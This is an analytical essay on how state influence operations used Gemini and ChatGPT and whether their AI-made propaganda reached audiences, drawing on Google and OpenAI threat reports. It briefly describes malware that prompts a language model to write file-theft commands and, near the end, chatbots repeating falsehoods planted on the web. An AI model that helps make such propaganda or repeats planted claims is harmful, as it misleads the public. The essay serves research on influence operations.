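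Poor quality alone can't explain DRAGONBRIDGE's small audience, because other sloppy AI channels have drawn enormous view counts. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that automated almost everything from scripts to thumbnails. At least one channel left a chatbot's framing text in its video descriptions. Some of the channels had more than a million subscribers. They covered war, which many people were already looking for, and the network had published steadily since summer 2025, whereas DRAGONBRIDGE scattered its videos over throwaway channels.

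ASPI's *Shadow Play* (2023) described a pro-China YouTube campaign, separate from DRAGONBRIDGE, that used AI voiceovers to praise China's progress in its technology contest with the United States. It had at least 30 channels, nearly 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy doubted that this audience was real, since some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. If so, the campaign bought or faked its popularity on a scale that DRAGONBRIDGE never managed. But if the audience was real, AI narration was good enough for a Chinese propaganda network to attract many viewers on YouTube, and DRAGONBRIDGE's failure had more to do with how it ran its channels.

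## Whether AI-made material reached live campaigns and real audiences

In January 2025, Google did not establish whether anything propagandists made with Gemini had appeared in a live campaign. Its analysts returned to the question in November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, and each time they had found no such material.

### Google's later reports

In November 2025, Google wrote that influence operators were still using Gemini to do research, translate text and write articles. Some had also asked for help with software to automate parts of their work. Google's analysts had not found the articles in circulation and had no evidence that the automation worked.

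In February 2026, Google again said it had found none of the content in live use, and it added Saudi Arabia to the countries whose operators it had seen. It also wrote that operators were producing satire and propaganda for "physical media, such as printed posters", which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Perhaps the analysts knew about the posters only from requests for designs and had no evidence that anyone had printed them.

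By May, Google had noticed that operators appeared more successful at building tools for their work and were making more use of AI-generated narration on contentious political topics. The progress with tools may matter because six months earlier Google could not confirm that any such tool worked. But Google didn't describe the tools, so they could be anything from a script that renames video files to a system that runs fake accounts.

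Google published its next update in September 2026. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), influence operators had become more productive at translation, writing and building personas, but had not made a major advance. Google had not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. This negative finding is more informative than the missing articles, because bots that argued with real people all day would be one of the clearest examples of a novel capability.

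But some operators had become more skilled at using the models. Ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations* described Iranians who wanted photorealistic faces for fake personas and asked a language model to write instructions for an image generator, specifying studio lighting, camera angles and skin texture. They also told models to act as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare when drafting narratives. In the January 2025 examples, Iranian operators had mostly asked for translations, rewrites and headlines.

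### "Beyond productivity" referred to malware

Google wrote at the start of its November 2025 report that adversaries were "no longer leveraging artificial intelligence (AI) just for productivity gains". The sentence refers to malware that uses AI while it is running, so it does not by itself reverse the January finding. One such program, PROMPTSTEAL, prompts a language model to write commands for copying documents from a victim's computer, then runs the output. Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine.

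In the same report, Google wrote that none of the influence operators' attempts had created "breakthrough capabilities" and that the activity resembled what it had seen in January. Google therefore kept its assessment of propaganda, although it had changed its assessment of hacking.

The same caution applies to Google's November 2026 report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which opens by describing threat actors who deploy teams of autonomous AI agents. Google uses "threat actors" for hackers, criminals and propagandists alike, so a general statement about them doesn't establish that propagandists deploy such teams.

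### Why Google might not find the content

Google can sometimes connect a prompt to a live operation. In its February 2026 report, Google described a hacking group that used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign.

An article can be harder to trace than an email address, which is the same in the prompt and in the attack. The operator can edit Gemini's draft, translate it, have somebody read it aloud over a video, or post it in a private chat group that Google's analysts never see. To recognise the article, the analysts would have to come across it and notice that it resembled a draft.

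How strongly Google's failure to find the articles suggests they weren't published depends on how often it would recognise one. Suppose operators published 100 Gemini drafts and Google had a 1% chance of recognising each, independently of the others. The chance of missing all 100 would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a 5% chance of recognising each, it would be about 0.6%. Google hasn't said how it searches or how often it succeeds, so outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

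Many uses of a chatbot also leave nothing public to find. An operator who asks Gemini to explain an idiom or summarise the foreign press may benefit a great deal without publishing any of its output. So the failure to find Gemini's articles is weak evidence that operators didn't use them. But Google has produced no example of a Gemini-written article that reached an audience, so any claim that such articles are shaping public opinion needs other evidence.

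### Cloned journalists in Operation Overload

Google's negative finding covers only material it had seen operators request. AI-made propaganda from other tools does reach live campaigns. DRAGONBRIDGE's presenters are one example. In May 2026, Google described another example from Operation Overload, a pro-Russia campaign that has long made fake videos with the branding of real news organisations.

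The operators took part of a genuine vertical video of a journalist reporting a story and followed it with their own montage, which had a voiceover that sounded like the same journalist. Google suspected AI voice cloning because the voices matched so closely, but it did not identify the tool.

Google treated the voice cloning as an improvement to an established tactic, which is fair because the campaign was already relying on the media's credibility. But without voice cloning, the operators would need a good impressionist for every journalist they wanted to imitate. They might manage that once or twice, but not easily as a routine. Of the influence cases in Google's reports, this one comes closest to something a group could not do with its existing staff.

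In the summary at the top of the report, Google wrote that AI tools help with "the fabrication of digital consensus" by producing synthetic media at scale, and gave Operation Overload as its example. This claim goes further than the example supports, because a fake consensus needs many people who seem to agree, and the body of the report describes the impersonation of individual journalists. Google also did not say how many videos there were or how many people watched them.

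### OpenAI's October 2026 cases

OpenAI, which can examine ChatGPT prompts much as Google examines Gemini's, provides better evidence about audiences. On 8 October 2026, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations whose material had reached real people, a Russian one called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines".

The Russians appeared to control a Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They did research in good faith, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work.

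The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk reported that the operators used ChatGPT to help forge documents, which they passed off as leaks, and to write scripts for audio clips. Some of this material spread online, and some of the claims attracted enough attention that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior rather than propaganda.

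One of those reports described a hoax in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered an event at one school, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

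The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch editors articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

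These cases don't contradict Google's reports, because the operators used ChatGPT and Google was looking for content made with Gemini. But they make it risky to generalise from Google's findings about Gemini to AI as a whole.

### AI's contribution and the planting of stories

The table separates what OpenAI and the press accounts reported about ChatGPT's role from how each part of the operations reached people.

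| Activity | ChatGPT's role | Route to an audience | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian articles | Improving long articles and preparing pitches | Editors, plus at least one site where anyone can post | Nearly 100 published or republished |
| Iranian comments | Writing them in batches | Social media | Little engagement |
| Russian fake leaks and recordings | Creating documents and audio scripts | Circulation online | Some false claims drew fact-checks and denials |
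| Peruvian school hoax | Reporting on it to superiors | Schools, then news outlets | An event at a school and a politician's response |

The two Iranian rows offer the best comparison, since the same operation used the same AI product for both. The comments got little or no attention, but the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers. OpenAI found the same pattern more widely. NPR reported that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts.

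This fits what OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told LAist in 2024. He said AI helps operators produce and translate more, but "if you don't have the distribution systems" to get content in front of people credibly, it will struggle to reach them. DRAGONBRIDGE's throwaway channels lacked the distribution and credibility that a newspaper provides when it accepts an article.

AI deserves some of the credit along with the planting. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was valuable to the Iranians "above and beyond just being a shortcut". It helped them write prose that legitimate outlets were willing to publish, which Linvill thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. If he is right, the operation needed both AI to get the articles past editors and the outlets to get them to readers.

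The pace of publication supports Linvill's view. About 100 articles in fifteen months is six or seven a month, or roughly one for each invented journalist. A few competent writers could have produced that many without AI. So the operators gained little from volume, and AI must have helped mostly with the quality of the writing. Google's description of AI's effect on threat actors, "faster and at higher volume", doesn't fit this case well.

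The gain may not have been large. OpenAI thought this operation looked like a commercial influence-for-hire business, which might well have had the money to hire a fluent writer. Some of the sites that carried the articles were also easy to publish on. One invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site, where staff don't review posts before publication. The Middle East Monitor better supports Linvill's view, since it published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. OpenAI's view was closer to Google's. In a passage Antoniuk quoted, it wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

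AI seems to have contributed less to the Russian operation's reach. The Peruvian hoax could have been done without a language model. It spread because schools trusted what looked like an official instruction, and because it concerned an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. The forged leaks are a better example of AI-assisted material that reached the public, but AI fakes were a minority of the Russians' work.

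### How far the stories travelled

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the Russian operation's reach as Category 5, making it the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. The rating seems to come from the Breakout Scale, a six-level framework that researchers use to describe how far an operation has spread. The Polish politician's public response made this the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had come across.

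News reports confirm that a school held an event and that the politician reacted, but the claim that Russian operatives caused this comes from the operatives' own reports to their superiors, which they had an obvious motive to exaggerate. OpenAI found that in other instances they had taken credit for events they weren't responsible for.

The Iranian figures also don't measure how many people read the articles. One outlet's nearly 2 million Facebook followers are its potential audience, and most followers of a page never see most of its posts. OpenAI counted publications, and a hundred published articles could have had a few thousand readers in total or a few million.

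Two other operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 had much less reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reported that most posts still got few views and that OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of level three. In June, OpenAI had described a Chinese operation that tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centres and energy prices, and had found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

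All of these operators used ChatGPT, so access to AI can't explain why some reached more people than others. OpenAI's cases also can't show how much AI added overall, because OpenAI only finds operations that use its products. Measuring AI's contribution would require comparing these operations with similar ones that didn't use AI.

### Production and persuasion

Even a large audience would not show that anybody believed the stories. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is still an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

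The DC Weekly study measured production and persuasion separately. The website published far more after it adopted AI, and its articles remained about as persuasive as before. The site's total influence could therefore have grown if the larger output brought in more readers. But the researchers gave the articles to survey participants, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra output attracted any readers. Getting material to readers is the distribution problem Nimmo described.

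Denials are also a poor measure of persuasion. A government may deny a claim because many people believe it, or simply because a journalist asked. The denial can also introduce the claim to people who had never heard it. The responses to the Russian fakes show that somebody noticed them, whereas DRAGONBRIDGE's material usually went unnoticed, but there is no survey of what Latin American audiences thought afterwards.

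### Chatbots that repeat planted falsehoods

Chatbots can also spread propaganda after an operator has published it. A chatbot may take in a false story through a web search or its training data, then repeat it to people who ask about the subject. The fake video about James Talarico shows that this has already happened during a Senate race.

Neither of Google's measures would register a chatbot repeating a story from an operation's video. The operator doesn't need to prompt Gemini, and reading the chatbot's answer doesn't add a view to the video. The audience figures for removed channels therefore no longer set an upper limit on how many people encountered a story. The story in a video with twelve views could reach thousands of people if a popular chatbot used the video as a source.

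This could also make posts useful to a propagandist even if nobody watches them, because a large number of posts might make a claim look well supported to a search system. Whether that works would depend on how the chatbot chooses and weighs its sources. A network like DRAGONBRIDGE might be easy to filter out because its text is garbled and its accounts are new. Articles in real outlets, such as those the Iranian operators placed, would be harder to exclude.

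Google is well placed to measure this route for its own products. It could check how often Gemini's answers cite websites and videos that Google's analysts have already linked to an influence operation, and how many users saw those answers. That count would miss falsehoods that a model learned in training and repeated without a citation.
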